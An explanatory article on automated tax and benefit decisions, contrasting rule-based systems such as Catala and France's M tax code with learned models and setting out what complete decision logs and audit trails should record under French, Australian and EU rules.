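# Complete decision logs and rule-based explanations in government systems, compared with black-box models

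## How governments automate tax and benefit decisions

Tax and benefit authorities have used computers to make many of their routine decisions for decades. In France, a program calculates the income tax of about 37 million households with no official involved, according to *Les algorithmes publics*, a guide from Etalab, the French government's open-data office. In the United States, platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN apply the eligibility rules for public benefits. Other programs only flag tax returns that look wrong or gather material for an official who will make the decision.

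Each of these operations can leave a record. A decision log is everything an authority stores about one decision: the facts the program used, the version of the rules it ran, the steps it took, and what officials did before and after. An explanation is an account of why the decision came out as it did, addressed to somebody. "Audit" can mean a tax audit, in which officials check a taxpayer's affairs, or an official audit, in which an independent body checks the authority itself, including its software.

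The phrase "rule-based explanation" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity matters more. It can mean a rule the program applied, or a rule an analyst fitted to imitate the outputs of a model that nobody can read. A notice could read "selected because expenses exceeded 40% of turnover" in either case. If the program applied that rule, the notice gives the actual reason for the result, but a fitted rule might match the model's decisions on most returns and not on this one.

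### Assessment, selection and the case file

Assessment means deciding how much a person owes or receives. The French income tax calculation does this without an official, but assessment can also involve one. Since November 2025, Australia has required the use of a program, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to classify how much aged-care funding a person can get. Human assessors collect the data, and the program sets the level. Assessors cannot override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry heard evidence on the tool. The Senate later passed a bill that would let people overrule it.

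Selection means choosing which people or returns to check. *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, gives an example involving property sales. The tax authority uses a model to estimate a property's value from its rental value, location, floor area and number of rooms. A program then flags sales where the seller declared far less than the estimate. The flag puts the file on a list from which an official may open a tax audit, and only that audit can change the seller's tax bill.

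Programs also prepare case files by assembling and ordering the material an official will review before deciding. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) uses models to score the likelihood of identity theft for every account in myID, the digital identity people use to log in to government services. Investigators receive the ranked results with the factors behind each score and decide whether to suspend the account, according to the ATO's AI transparency statement (2025). The models therefore both select cases and supply material for the case files.

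A mistake has different consequences in each job. An error in an assessment makes the amount wrong until somebody challenges it. An error in selection puts an honest taxpayer through an audit or lets a fraudulent return pass unnoticed. The damage from an error in a case file depends on how far the official relies on the file, which a log that covers only the software would not show.

### Rules, readable models and black boxes

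The other distinction is how the program got its rules. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government systems by what they allow people to do. It puts two systems in different categories only when the technical difference between them affects a public value, such as a citizen's ability to contest a decision or an auditor's ability to inspect its logic.

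Rule-based systems, also called hand-coded systems, follow steps that people wrote. They suit tax and benefits law because much of it already consists of thresholds, rates and conditions. Around 30% of tax administrations have told the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, that they publish all their tax law in a form that software can process, and another 15% said they publish some of it that way.

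Written rules can be hard to follow or unfair. Thousands of them can interact in ways that no person can keep track of. The American benefits platforms failed mostly where programmers had coded the rules wrongly or distorted the policy behind them. Rystrøm and colleagues also give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break, which is easy to understand but may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

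A learned model gets its rules from past data. Some learned models stay readable, at least to experts, and these are the typology's glass-box systems. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can look up the weights and see which facts raise a score. Reading the weights doesn't settle whether those facts should count, because a model trained on old records will reproduce the inequalities in them.

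Even an expert cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output. Deep neural networks are the usual example, and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, are another. The boundary between black-box and readable models is not sharp, since people cannot follow a regression with thousands of variables either. When auditors cannot follow a model's workings, they have to test how it behaves, and any explanation of a single result is an approximation made afterwards. Authorities accept this because black-box models do better on images, free text and data with very many variables. The typology has two further classes, general-purpose systems such as large language models and agentic systems that act on their own over many steps. Both are special cases of the black box.

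Researchers often mix up these types of system. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed influential public-administration papers and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate the research but then studied another. For example, a paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a benefits calculator that follows written rules.

### Two tax authorities and the word "AI"

France's tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), uses both written rules and learned models. It calculates income tax with predefined rules and relies on a data-mining system, CFVR, to choose whom to audit. It began developing CFVR in 2013.

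DGFiP's *Bilan du contrôle fiscal*, the ministry's press kit, gives official figures for that system. In it, the minister David Amiel wrote that AI guided more than 57% of tax audits of businesses and more than 63% of audits of individuals in 2025. The deputy Mathilde Feld's *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques* (2026) gives the exact shares as 57.3% and 63.1%, and its series for businesses starts at 13.9% in 2018. An inner page of the press kit gives lower figures, 52% and 54.6%, which cover only the files that certain directorates closed. Anyone quoting a French percentage therefore needs to state which files it covers.

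The word "guided" also overstates how far the central lists determine which files are audited. Every quarter, a central office sends local audit services lists of files with a particular anomaly. Local teams use their knowledge of the area to sort these lists and decide which files merit an audit. In February 2026, the government stated in its answer to Le Gall's written parliamentary question, *Lutter plus justement et plus efficacement contre la fraude fiscale*, that no audit starts automatically and that an official must first confirm each selection.

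Not all of the "AI" learns from data. Leduc (2024), in *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal*, describes two methods inside CFVR. In one, tax specialists write rules based on their experience of earlier audits, and the program applies them to every file. The other uses statistical techniques: models that learn from past audit results, models that look for unusual cases in a group that should be alike, and network analysis that finds taxpayers closely linked to known fraudsters. The published shares do not separate the two methods, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many audits began with a learned model and how many with a written rule.

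Data-mining lists lead to a large share of audits but not a large share of the money audits bring in. In 2023, an audit from one of these lists brought in 3,473 euros on average, compared with 16,676 euros for one chosen by local officials, according to national audit office figures that Feld cites. The lists may still be worth having if the audits they lead to are quick, but that is a guess, because the authority does not record how long its staff spend on each audit.

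The Australian Taxation Office's transparency statement does not count rules-based analytics, "which are often if-then statements", as AI because such programs do not infer how to produce their outputs. It would therefore exclude the rules that French tax specialists write for CFVR, which contribute to the French AI figure.

Santhebennur (2026), in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, reported in November that the office says it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or to determine what a taxpayer owes. The trade publication had asked how the office issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices, which concern unpaid company taxes and pension charges, in a single financial year. Under the office's own definition, this more recent denial rules out learned models in assessment but leaves open how much of the work if-then programs do. Jeremy Hirschhorn, a second commissioner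 of the office, had told a parliamentary committee that it has used "what would be described as AI for decades".

The ATO has also changed its written commitments slightly. In February 2025 it noted in its transparency statement that it does not use AI for administrative action. By May 2026 it had removed that note but kept its promise that a human will always make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights.

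On this evidence, "government machine learning" is a poor description of the systems that determine what people owe. France uses written rules to assess this, and the Australian office says it uses nothing beyond such rules that it would count as AI. Both countries use learned models mostly to help decide whom to check. To evaluate a claim that an authority keeps full logs of its AI's reasoning, one first needs to know what the program is used for and whether people wrote its rules.

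### Why an authority owes reasons, and to whom

Administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to tell people the reasons for consequential decisions that affect them. Private firms often have no such duty. Etalab compares public algorithms with Google's search ranking and Uber's pricing, and finds three differences: public algorithms should serve the general interest, they often carry out the law, and people usually cannot avoid them. A taxpayer, for example, cannot choose a different tax office. Owens, Stern and colleagues note in *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age* that the authority to levy tax traditionally comes from the legislature. An official therefore needs to name the legal provision behind a tax demand to show that they have the right to make it.

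French data-protection law lets people find out and contest the logic of an automated decision that has legal effects for them, whether a private firm or a public body made it. Public bodies must disclose more than private firms. If a person asks, the public body must provide roughly what a decision log would contain: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights applied to the case, and what operations the program carried out.

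The duty is stricter still for decisions with no human involvement, where the authority must understand its own system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the case. Etalab concludes that machine learning which nobody can explain may serve only as an aid to a human decision. That gives French authorities a legal reason not to let black-box models make assessments. The transparency duties for algorithms do not cover audit selection, because the law protects secrets about how offences are detected. The duty to explain is therefore strongest where written rules already make explaining feasible, and weakest in audit selection, where learned models are used. The European Union's AI Act does little to correct this, because it states that systems which tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk.

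People outside the authority want different things from an explanation of a decision. The person affected wants to know whether the amount is right, which facts it is based on, and how to get a mistake corrected. A court hearing an appeal also looks at that one case, but asks whether the law and the evidence support the result.

An official auditor examines many cases and the organisation that handles them. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), a report to parliament by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), is an audit of this type. It found the tax office's arrangements for designing, developing and deploying AI models "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, according to Wilson's *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI* (2025). A tax office could compute every bill correctly and still do badly in such an audit,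 for instance if nobody was responsible for checking its models.

The public, including journalists, researchers and elected representatives, mostly wants to know what the rules are and whom they burden. The French deputy Arnaud Le Gall raised this with the government, alleging that the tax authority's targeting, like the family benefits agency's risk score, affects poorer households most. The government replied that no algorithm gives all households a fraud score based on their income or wealth. Even a detailed log for one household could not settle this dispute, because the allegation is about how the system treats some households relative to others.

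## What a rule-based program records as it decides

Section 121 of the United States tax code lets people who sell their home pay no income tax on some or all of the profit. Its first few paragraphs contain most of the difficulties a programmer meets when turning a statute into code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses the section to introduce a programming language of the same name, designed for legal rules. Running the Catala version of Section 121 on a sale produces an execution trace, a record of each step the program ran and each value it computed.

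### From the statute to the code

Paragraph (a) of section 121 excludes the gain from the seller's income if, during the five years before the sale, the seller owned the home for at least two years in total and used it as a main residence for at least two years in total. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exclusion to $250,000. Other paragraphs raise that limit for some couples and surviving spouses, and deny the exclusion to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years.

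A Catala file places the code for each paragraph of a statute directly below that paragraph, a practice called literate programming. Catala's designers expect a programmer and a lawyer to write this code together, although language models can also draft it. The pair begin by declaring the things the statute relies on: the seller, the gain, the date of sale, and the periods of ownership and residence. Under paragraph (a) they write one rule for the ownership test, another for the residence test, and a third that holds when the seller passes both. A formula then sets the exclusion to the whole gain if the seller passes both tests and to zero otherwise. Under paragraph (b)(1) they write `definition gain_cap equals $250,000` and a formula that limits the exclusion to that amount.

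Someone who read only paragraph (a) would get the wrong answer for a large gain, because the cap comes later in the text. Catala's programmers can still write the code in the statute's order. The compiler, which turns the source code into a program a computer can run, works out which values depend on which others and orders the calculation to match. It rejects code in which two values depend on each other. Because the trace follows the order of calculation instead of the order of the law, each line needs a pointer back to its clause.

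Catala's interpreter, which runs the code directly, provides these pointers. For each value, it prints the name, the result, the line of code that produced it and the heading of the legal paragraph above that line. The 2021 paper includes an excerpt from a run with a gain of $350,000. The log shows that the program calculated 1,461 days from an ownership period of 1 January 2017 to 1 January 2021 and that the ownership test succeeded. It then lists an exclusion of $350,000 under "(a) Exclusion" and the final amount of $250,000 under "(b) Limitations". The designers built this log for debugging, so that a lawyer and a programmer could watch a test case run. They thought they could extend it into a legal explanation for citizens, but that would take further work.

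### The same sale with 800 and 700 days of residence

Suppose a single owner sells her home at a gain of $310,000. In the five years before the sale she owned it for 1,500 days and lived in it for 800, and she has not used the exclusion on another sale in the past two years. A second run changes only the time she lived there, to 700 days. The table lists the steps of both runs, with plain words in place of variable names.

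| Step | Lived in for 800 days | Lived in for 700 days | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the sale | $310,000 | $310,000 | 121(a) |
| Days owned in the last five years | 1,500 | 1,500 | 121(a) |
| Days lived in during the last five years | 800 | 700 | 121(a) |
| Ownership test (at least 730 days) | met | met | 121(a) |
| Residence test (at least 730 days) | met | not met | 121(a) |
| Both tests together | met | not met | 121(a) |
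| Exclusion before the cap | $310,000 | $0 | 121(a) |
| Cap | $250,000 | $250,000 | 121(b)(1) |
| Exclusion | $250,000 | $0 | 121(b)(1) |

The program ends after calculating the exclusion. Another part of the tax calculation has to subtract the exclusion from the gain, which leaves $60,000 taxable in the run with 800 days and the full $310,000 in the run with 700. This subtraction is only implicit in Section 121. A log of the seller's whole tax bill would also have to cover the code that performs it.

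The cap appears in both runs but affects only one. With 700 days of residence, the program still looks up the $250,000 limit, compares it with an exclusion of zero and changes nothing. A trace lists what the program did, so a rule can appear in it without affecting the result.

In Catala, every yes-or-no condition starts out false, and a rule can only make it true, so "not met" on the residence test means only that no rule succeeded. To find the reason, the seller has to look two lines further up at the count of 700 days, which is 30 days short. If the program recorded only the rules that succeeded, she would learn that she had no exclusion without seeing the day count behind that result.

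### Choices that the trace exposes

The statute requires "2 years" of residence, but the code requires 730 days. Two calendar years contain 731 days when they include a 29 February. Someone who moved in on 1 January 2023 and moved out on 31 December 2024 lived there for 730 days, counting from one date to the other. She passes the test in the code even though she is a day short of two calendar years.

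The programmers based their choice on Treasury regulation 1.121-1(c)(1), under which a year in this context always has 365 days, and noted the regulation in a comment beside the code. However, the log excerpt in the paper doesn't include comments, and its pointer for the 730-day comparison leads to section 121(a), which doesn't contain the number 730. A lawyer who reads the trace can see that somebody turned "2 years" into a number, but has to look elsewhere for the basis.

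Other choices are harder to spot. The same code counts the five-year window before the sale in calendar years, by adding five years to a date, so it measures years in two ways when applying a single sentence of the statute. The log doesn't show this, because it prints only the input periods and the resulting number of days. The code also keeps separate lists for ownership and residence, because the periods do not have to overlap. A person could rent a flat and live in it for two years, then buy it, live elsewhere for two years and still qualify when selling it. The trace does show these two separate counts, where a reader of the statute might have expected one.

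The pointers depend on the version of the code. The log in the 2021 paper places the 730-day comparison at line 191, but in the paper's own code listing the comparison comes several lines earlier and one of its variables has a different name. The log evidently came from a slightly different version. The mismatch is harmless in a research paper, but a taxpayer who looked up line 191 in the wrong version of the rules would find the wrong rule.

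### Base rules and exceptions

Statutes usually give the general case first and the special cases afterwards. Most programming languages encourage programmers to do the reverse, listing the most specific cases first and ending with a catch-all. Catala follows the statute's order by building on default logic, a form of reasoning in which a conclusion holds unless an exception overrides it.

Each value in Catala has a base rule and any number of exceptions, and each exception has its own condition. Merigoux and colleagues write this as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :– v⟩, where the e's are the exceptions, c is the condition of the base rule and v is the value the base rule gives. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

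- If exactly one exception applies, its value is the result, and the program does not evaluate the base rule.
- If no exception applies and c is true, the result is v.
- If no exception applies and c is false, the rule gives no value, and the program falls back on a more general rule if there is one.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with a conflict error.

An exception can have its own exceptions, so the rules for one value form a tree. The programmers set the order of priority when they write the code, and the program cannot change it during a run.

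Section 121(b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return if either spouse passes the ownership test, both pass the residence test, and neither has used the exclusion on another sale in the past two years. The Catala code marks this rule with the word `exception`. Without that word, both the $250,000 rule and the $500,000 rule would apply to such a couple, and the program would stop because neither rule would have priority.

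A trace has to record which exception applied, because different exceptions can lead to the same number. Paragraph (b)(4) also sets a cap of $500,000, for a surviving spouse who sells within two years of the other spouse's death. An official who doubts a couple's claim would ask for the joint return and evidence of where both spouses lived. For a surviving spouse, the official would need the date of death and the couple's situation just before it. If the trace recorded only the $500,000 cap, nobody could tell which evidence matters or which paragraph to dispute.

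People also want to know why an exception did not apply to them. Catala's log shows which definition applied, but for a couple who did not qualify for the exception, that might be only the base rule. The programmers partly solved this by giving the test for couples its own true-or-false variable, which has a separate line in the log. If they had written the same conditions directly into the exception, the test would have had no line of its own. How much a reader can learn from the log depends on how finely the programmers divided the law into named steps.

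The couples rule, as the 2021 paper prints it, also contains a mistake. The code should test each spouse's own periods of residence, but it uses the first spouse's periods for both. A couple could therefore pass a residence test that both must meet, and receive the higher cap, when only the first spouse had lived in the home. The mistake is there even though lawyers specialising in the US tax code worked on the code with the programmers, and the statute appeared directly above it. Recalculating the result would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic would be correct at every step. But the trace would show the first spouse's dates in the second spouse's residence test, and the couple would be well placed to notice.

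Deciding which exception takes priority sometimes requires a legal judgement that is not in the text of the law. Catala's *Tutorial* uses a fictional income tax in which Article 5 sets special rates for people without children and Article 6 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. A childless person who earns $8,000 meets both conditions, so the program stops with a conflict. The tutorial advises programmers to call in the team's lawyer instead of fixing the conflict themselves. It ranks Article 6 higher because that article comes later and favours the taxpayer. A trace would then record that Article 6 applied, but not the reason for ranking it above Article 5.

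The tutorial's code for Article 6 also tests for an income of $10,000 or less, but the article exempts people earning less than $10,000. A childless person who earned exactly $10,000 would owe $2,000 under the text and nothing under the code. Placing the law beside the code makes such errors easier to find, though this one evidently went unnoticed.

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on law and computation, raises the more basic objection that the people who write Catala code usually have no judicial authority to settle what the law means, though readers may still treat the code as authoritative. Courts can also change their interpretation of a clause, or of a fundamental right that affects it, without anyone amending the text. Until someone finds and rewrites the affected code, its traces will accurately record how the program applied an interpretation that the courts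 have abandoned.

### What a trace of the French income tax would look like

The section 121 trace is readable partly because Catala's designers chose the language's keywords with lawyers. They also showed the code to 15 law graduates in Paris, who mostly had a good opinion of it. The graduates gave more mixed answers when asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required and nothing more. The test was informal, and the graduates knew French law better than American law.

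Most government rules are in older languages. The French tax authority, DGFiP, calculates income tax with a program written in M, a language it created for the purpose in 1990. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, showed an excerpt from the 2020 version that ends with a two-line formula. This is the first line:

```
PSOLBASE_DEF = positif(FLAG_TRTARDIF) * positif(FLAG_RETARD) * PSOLBASE_MAJO
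```

The function `positif` gives 1 if a number is greater than zero and 0 if it is not. The second line adds `PSOLBASE_REF` multiplied by 1 when `FLAG_TRTARDIF` is off and by 0 when it is on, so the programmers have written a choice as a multiplication. The result is `PSOLBASE_REF` when `FLAG_TRTARDIF` is off. When it is on, the result is `PSOLBASE_MAJO` if `FLAG_RETARD` is also on and zero if it is off. The names seem to refer to late filing and a surcharge, since *retard* and *tardif* are French words for lateness and *majoration* means an increase.

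For a taxpayer with both flags on, the trace might read: `FLAG_TRTARDIF` 1, `FLAG_RETARD` 1, `PSOLBASE_MAJO` 1,200, `PSOLBASE_REF` undefined, `PSOLBASE_DEF` 1,200. A programmer could check every value, but the taxpayer would not learn from it what she had done late, what the 1,200 measured or which article of law allowed the authority to charge her.

She might also wonder why the total is 1,200 when part of the sum is undefined. In M, a box left blank on the tax form has an undefined value, which counts as zero when added to a number but makes the result undefined when multiplied by anything. The second line of the formula multiplies zero by an undefined value, so the result is undefined, and adding it to 1,200 gives 1,200. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, needed over a year to reconstruct this and the language's other unusual behaviour.

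M gives every variable a short description in ordinary language, so a better trace could print "Checkbox: Single" where the code has `V_0AC`. But these descriptions connect variables to the tax form, not to the law. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, concludes that only the person who wrote an M expression could tell which article of the tax code it is meant to model. One article of law can also correspond to several rules in different parts of the program. The code is hard to trace to the law partly because, in French agencies, lawyers write a specification in ordinary French and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute.

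The length of the trace is another problem. The 2018 version of the M program has 92,000 lines in 48 files and more than 27,000 variables. Merigoux and colleagues expanded it into 656,020 single instructions, which their compiler reduced to 129,683 without changing the results. When they limited the inputs to marital status and the couple's two salaries, and the output to the income tax, 553 instructions were enough. A simple household's trace could therefore be fairly short if someone first removed every step that dealt with boxes the household had left blank.

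For a single decision, DGFiP also runs the M rules several times on the same household, each time with different settings. One run calculates the tax without the household's tax benefits and keeps a handful of the results for later runs. The same variable can therefore have several values within one decision, and a trace has to show which run each value came from. The instructions for these repeated runs were in 35,000 lines of C code, which DGFiP had not published because it feared that malicious inputs might exploit some flaw. Outsiders therefore could not reproduce a tax bill from the published M rules alone.

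The M code consists entirely of rules that people wrote, and a specialist can follow any line of it. A taxpayer or a judge would get little more from its raw trace than from the workings of a black-box model. But with M, an expert can translate the trace into French for them, step by step, and each step will be one that the program actually took.

### Rebuilding the tax program and checking it

Merigoux and colleagues wrote Mlang, a new compiler for M, to replace DGFiP's old one and make the whole calculation public. At first they used DGFiP's online simulator without seeing its code. They entered invented households, compared the results with their own and corrected their understanding of the language. DGFiP later let them read the unpublished code in its offices, on condition that they took nothing away. They then designed a small companion language, M++, to express the repeated runs of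 the calculation without C.

The researchers tested Mlang in three ways. DGFiP's lawyers write test households by hand every year, and Mlang gave the official result for all 476 usable ones. The researchers then altered these households at random to produce 1,267 more valid cases, and Mlang's results matched the old system's on all of them. The random cases were so similar to the originals that they covered few new situations, so the team also used a fuzzer, a tool that searches automatically for inputs that make a program behave in new ways. It found about 30,000 valid households, which the team reduced to 275 distinct cases. These tested parts of the calculation that the official tests never reached, and they exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

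The team also tested whether tiny errors could build up over thousands of steps, since tax programs store numbers with limited precision. Using far more precise numbers did not change the results, but changing the rounding rule produced wrong ones. Anyone recomputing a French tax bill from its trace therefore has to round exactly as DGFiP does.

By September 2022, Mlang passed all of DGFiP's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's own page, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*. Mlang's developers caution that this shows only that it reproduces DGFiP's calculation. If the M rules misstate the law, Mlang will too. The lawyers' test cases can catch such errors, but only in situations the lawyers thought of. In 2020 the researchers also lacked the tests for tax that DGFiP adjusts after an audit.

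DGFiP had approved replacing its old compiler by the time the 2020 paper appeared, and the researchers expected Mlang to process all French income tax returns within a few years. They closed their public repository to further changes on 30 January 2026. Code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*, an entry in a government software catalogue, lists a repository under DGFiP's account that dates from about the same time, which suggests that the authority has taken over the work.

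### Coding the French benefits

Catala's designers also used their language to program the rules for France's family benefits, which depend on the number and ages of the children, the household's income and location, and who has custody. The rules come from 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. The Catala version takes about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

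Merigoux and colleagues compared its results with the state's official benefits simulator and found no differences. They could not test the case of a child in the care of social services because the simulator had no option for it, so they read the simulator's source code, which is part of OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits. There they found an unrelated error. Under article L755-12, the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. OpenFisca's programmers had left this exception out, and they corrected the code after the researchers told them.

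The paper's summary describes this as a bug in the official implementation of the French benefits. The bug was in the simulator, which people use to estimate what they might receive. The family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates the actual payments with a different system, and the researchers did not show that that system had the same error or that any family received the wrong amount.

A trace would not have revealed the error in the simulator. For an overseas family with one child and a high income, it would have listed the income cap, the correct income and a correct calculation. It would not have shown the missing exception, because nobody had written that exception into the program. The researchers found the error because they had already worked through the law article by article and could compare the two programs. The published source code made that comparison possible.

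Housing benefits were a larger test. Merigoux (2022) puts the scheme at more than 5.5 million recipients and about 18 billion euros a year, with six calculation methods and four formulas. The team gathered 106 pages of law and wrote 7,000 lines of code, which together form a 285-page document that alternates between law and code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours programming together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. Merigoux counts the total as one and a half to two months of one person's time.

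During this work the team found errors in the law itself. An executive order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 euros, and a table of parameters was missing. The government corrected both in an order of 29 July 2022. A program that applied the uncorrected order exactly would have calculated the wrong payment and produced an accurate trace of that calculation.

Two months is a short time for a scheme of this size, but it covers only the calculation, and the language's designers did the work. CNAF's own software for its various benefits runs to 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and a replacement would have to work alongside it. The pace in the American example was less encouraging. In four two-hour sessions, the designers and their lawyers coded roughly 15% of section 121. They thought a small team could code the whole federal tax code in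 a few years, but nobody has tested that estimate yet.

### Where Catala stands in 2026

CNAF and DGFiP have each carried out a proof of concept with Catala, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). These trials don't mean that either agency uses Catala to calculate real payments or tax bills. The project won the award, a French research prize, in February from 48 applications.

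In 2021 Catala's log came from the interpreter, which suits a programmer testing a rule. An agency that handles millions of cases would instead compile the rules into a faster program in a language such as C or Java. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law*, which reproduces the project's release notes up to the preliminary version 1.0.0-alpha, shows that the developers have since unified the traces of interpreted and compiled programs. They have also added a tool that helps explain a result and an export to JSON, a standard data format that other software can store and search. An authority that adopted Catala could therefore keep a trace from the program that produced the decision, instead of reconstructing one afterwards with a different tool.

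## What a log must contain to be complete

A complete log must record where each input came from, as well as the trace of each decision the program makes. The home seller with 700 days of residence can use her trace to check that 700 days lead to an exclusion of zero. But the trace doesn't show where the 700 came from, so it won't help her if she thinks a clerk mistyped the figure.

Whether a log is complete depends on the question it must answer. Most disputes about automated decisions concern one of three questions, each requiring a different standard of completeness: whether anyone can recompute the result, whether the law allowed each step, or who and what influenced the outcome.

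### Replay, legal and procedural completeness

A log meets the replay standard if someone who runs the same program on the logged inputs gets the same result. The log must record the exact inputs, the exact version of the program and anything else that affected the run. For French income tax, that includes the rounding rule and the settings of each repeated run.

The same inputs can yield different outputs if a model chooses among outputs at random or if an agency retrains it between runs. A log for a learned model therefore has to identify the trained version and, if the program uses random numbers, the starting value that generated them. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) argues that machine learning conflicts with the rule of law because the same inputs do not yield the same outputs, but that is too broad, since a fixed logistic regression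 gives the same score every time.

The legal standard requires the log to cite the authority for each step, which may be a statute, a regulation or an agency's own policy manual. The log has to distinguish these, because a statute prevails over a manual that conflicts with it. Catala's pointers meet most of this requirement. A program can check that a pointer exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the clause it points to supports the step, as with the 730-day test.

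The procedural standard requires the log to record every action by a person or a machine that shaped the outcome. Some of these actions happen before the calculation, such as picking the file or typing in a figure, and others happen afterwards, such as an official changing the amount. This standard is the hardest to verify because the arithmetic looks complete even when an action is missing from the log.

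The same field can serve all three standards, but each needs something different from it:

| Field | For replay | For the legal standard | For the procedural standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each value exactly as the program read it | The provision that makes the fact relevant | The source of each value, and who entered or changed it |
| Rules | The exact program version and settings | The clause behind each rule | Who changed a rule, and who approved the change |
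| Parameters, such as rates and thresholds | The numbers the program used | The law or order that set them | Who loaded them, and when |
| Default values | The value the program filled in | The provision that allows a substitute | A mark that nobody supplied the value, and any attempt to obtain it |
| Overrides | The program's result and the official's | The power to depart from the program's result | Who did it, when and why |
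| Authorisation | Not needed | The responsible person and any delegation of power | The people who in fact acted |
| Time | Any date the program used in the calculation | The period the decision covers, and the law for that period | When each action took place |

The two entries for people in the authorisation row often name different people. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), which advises Australian officials on commissioning legislation, states that a law allowing automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. Such a law typically treats the program's decision as that person's own. The nominee is usually a minister or a senior agency official, who is unlikely to have seen the case. A log with a single field for the decision-maker could name the same agency head for every decision and omit the clerks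 who entered the income figures.

### What official guidance asks for

Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, published an early report on such systems in 2004. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan 2007), a speech McMillan gave as Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the council's findings and recommendations. Agencies were already using or planning programs to set tax rates and penalties, decide family benefits and rank defence officers for promotion. The council drew up 27 principles for designing these programs, based on lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency.

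McMillan launched a more practical guide for the people who build the systems. According to the guide, records should identify the official who made a decision, the document that delegated the power to that official and the source of each rule. He described a computer program for veterans' compensation that led officials through more than 9,700 rules and 2,000 pages of legislation. Few officials could find the source of a rule in a system of that size unless the program recorded it.

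Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, drew on the council's report when she proposed that all American benefits systems produce audit trails. At a minimum, a trail would record the facts, who entered them, how that person had assessed them, and the rule behind every "mini-decision". She argued that constitutional due process entitles people to meaningful notice of a decision against them, which an agency cannot give without a record of the reasons. Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, produced no audit trails, so a family whose child suddenly lost health cover would have needed an expert witness to show that the computer was wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also lists missing audit trails among the reasons people found these decisions hard to challenge.

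CBMS also asked people who applied for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron requested the system's decision tables and the accompanying notes, but received only corrections to the tables, so she could not establish whether the question came from a programmer or a policy official. Even a perfect log of each applicant's case would not have settled this, because somebody chose to include the question before any applicant used the system. A log that meets the procedural standard needs a link to the history of the rules as well as their current text.

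The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the current Australian guide, has the most detailed list. The audit trail should start with the legal authority for the decision and link every key decision point to legislation, policy or procedure. It should record who created, changed or viewed a document, what they changed and when. Users should not be able to alter the trail. When a decision involves judgement, the system should require officials to record their reasoning. These items mostly serve the legal and procedural standards. For replay, the guide advises agencies to keep old versions of the rules in working order if they may have to make backdated decisions, and to keep all elements of a calculation available on request.

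Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they introduce an automated decision system, covers many of the same points. It also includes questions about whether the audit trail identifies the system version used for each decision and whether the department logs overrides.

The items on the Australian checklist are not mandatory. iTnews reported that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. Kate Chaney MP's private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, followed in September and would write a mandatory framework into law.

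The Australian guidance developed around written rules. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adapts the idea to machine learning, basing its approach on English administrative law. English courts generally ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. One test is whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. To apply this test to a learned model, a court can examine which factors the designers chose, what data they trained it on and what the agency entered in the case. The court mostly does not need to understand the model's inner workings.

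Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if it leaves the records that a review needs. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, so the records range from procurement contracts and discarded designs to what the official's screen displayed. They insist on logging what actually happened because daily practice often departs from the manual.

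Under this framework, what to record at each stage depends on who is likely to ask for an account and what that person needs. This is sensible, but an authority that expects no awkward questions could use it to justify recording very little. A fixed list of fields makes that harder.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

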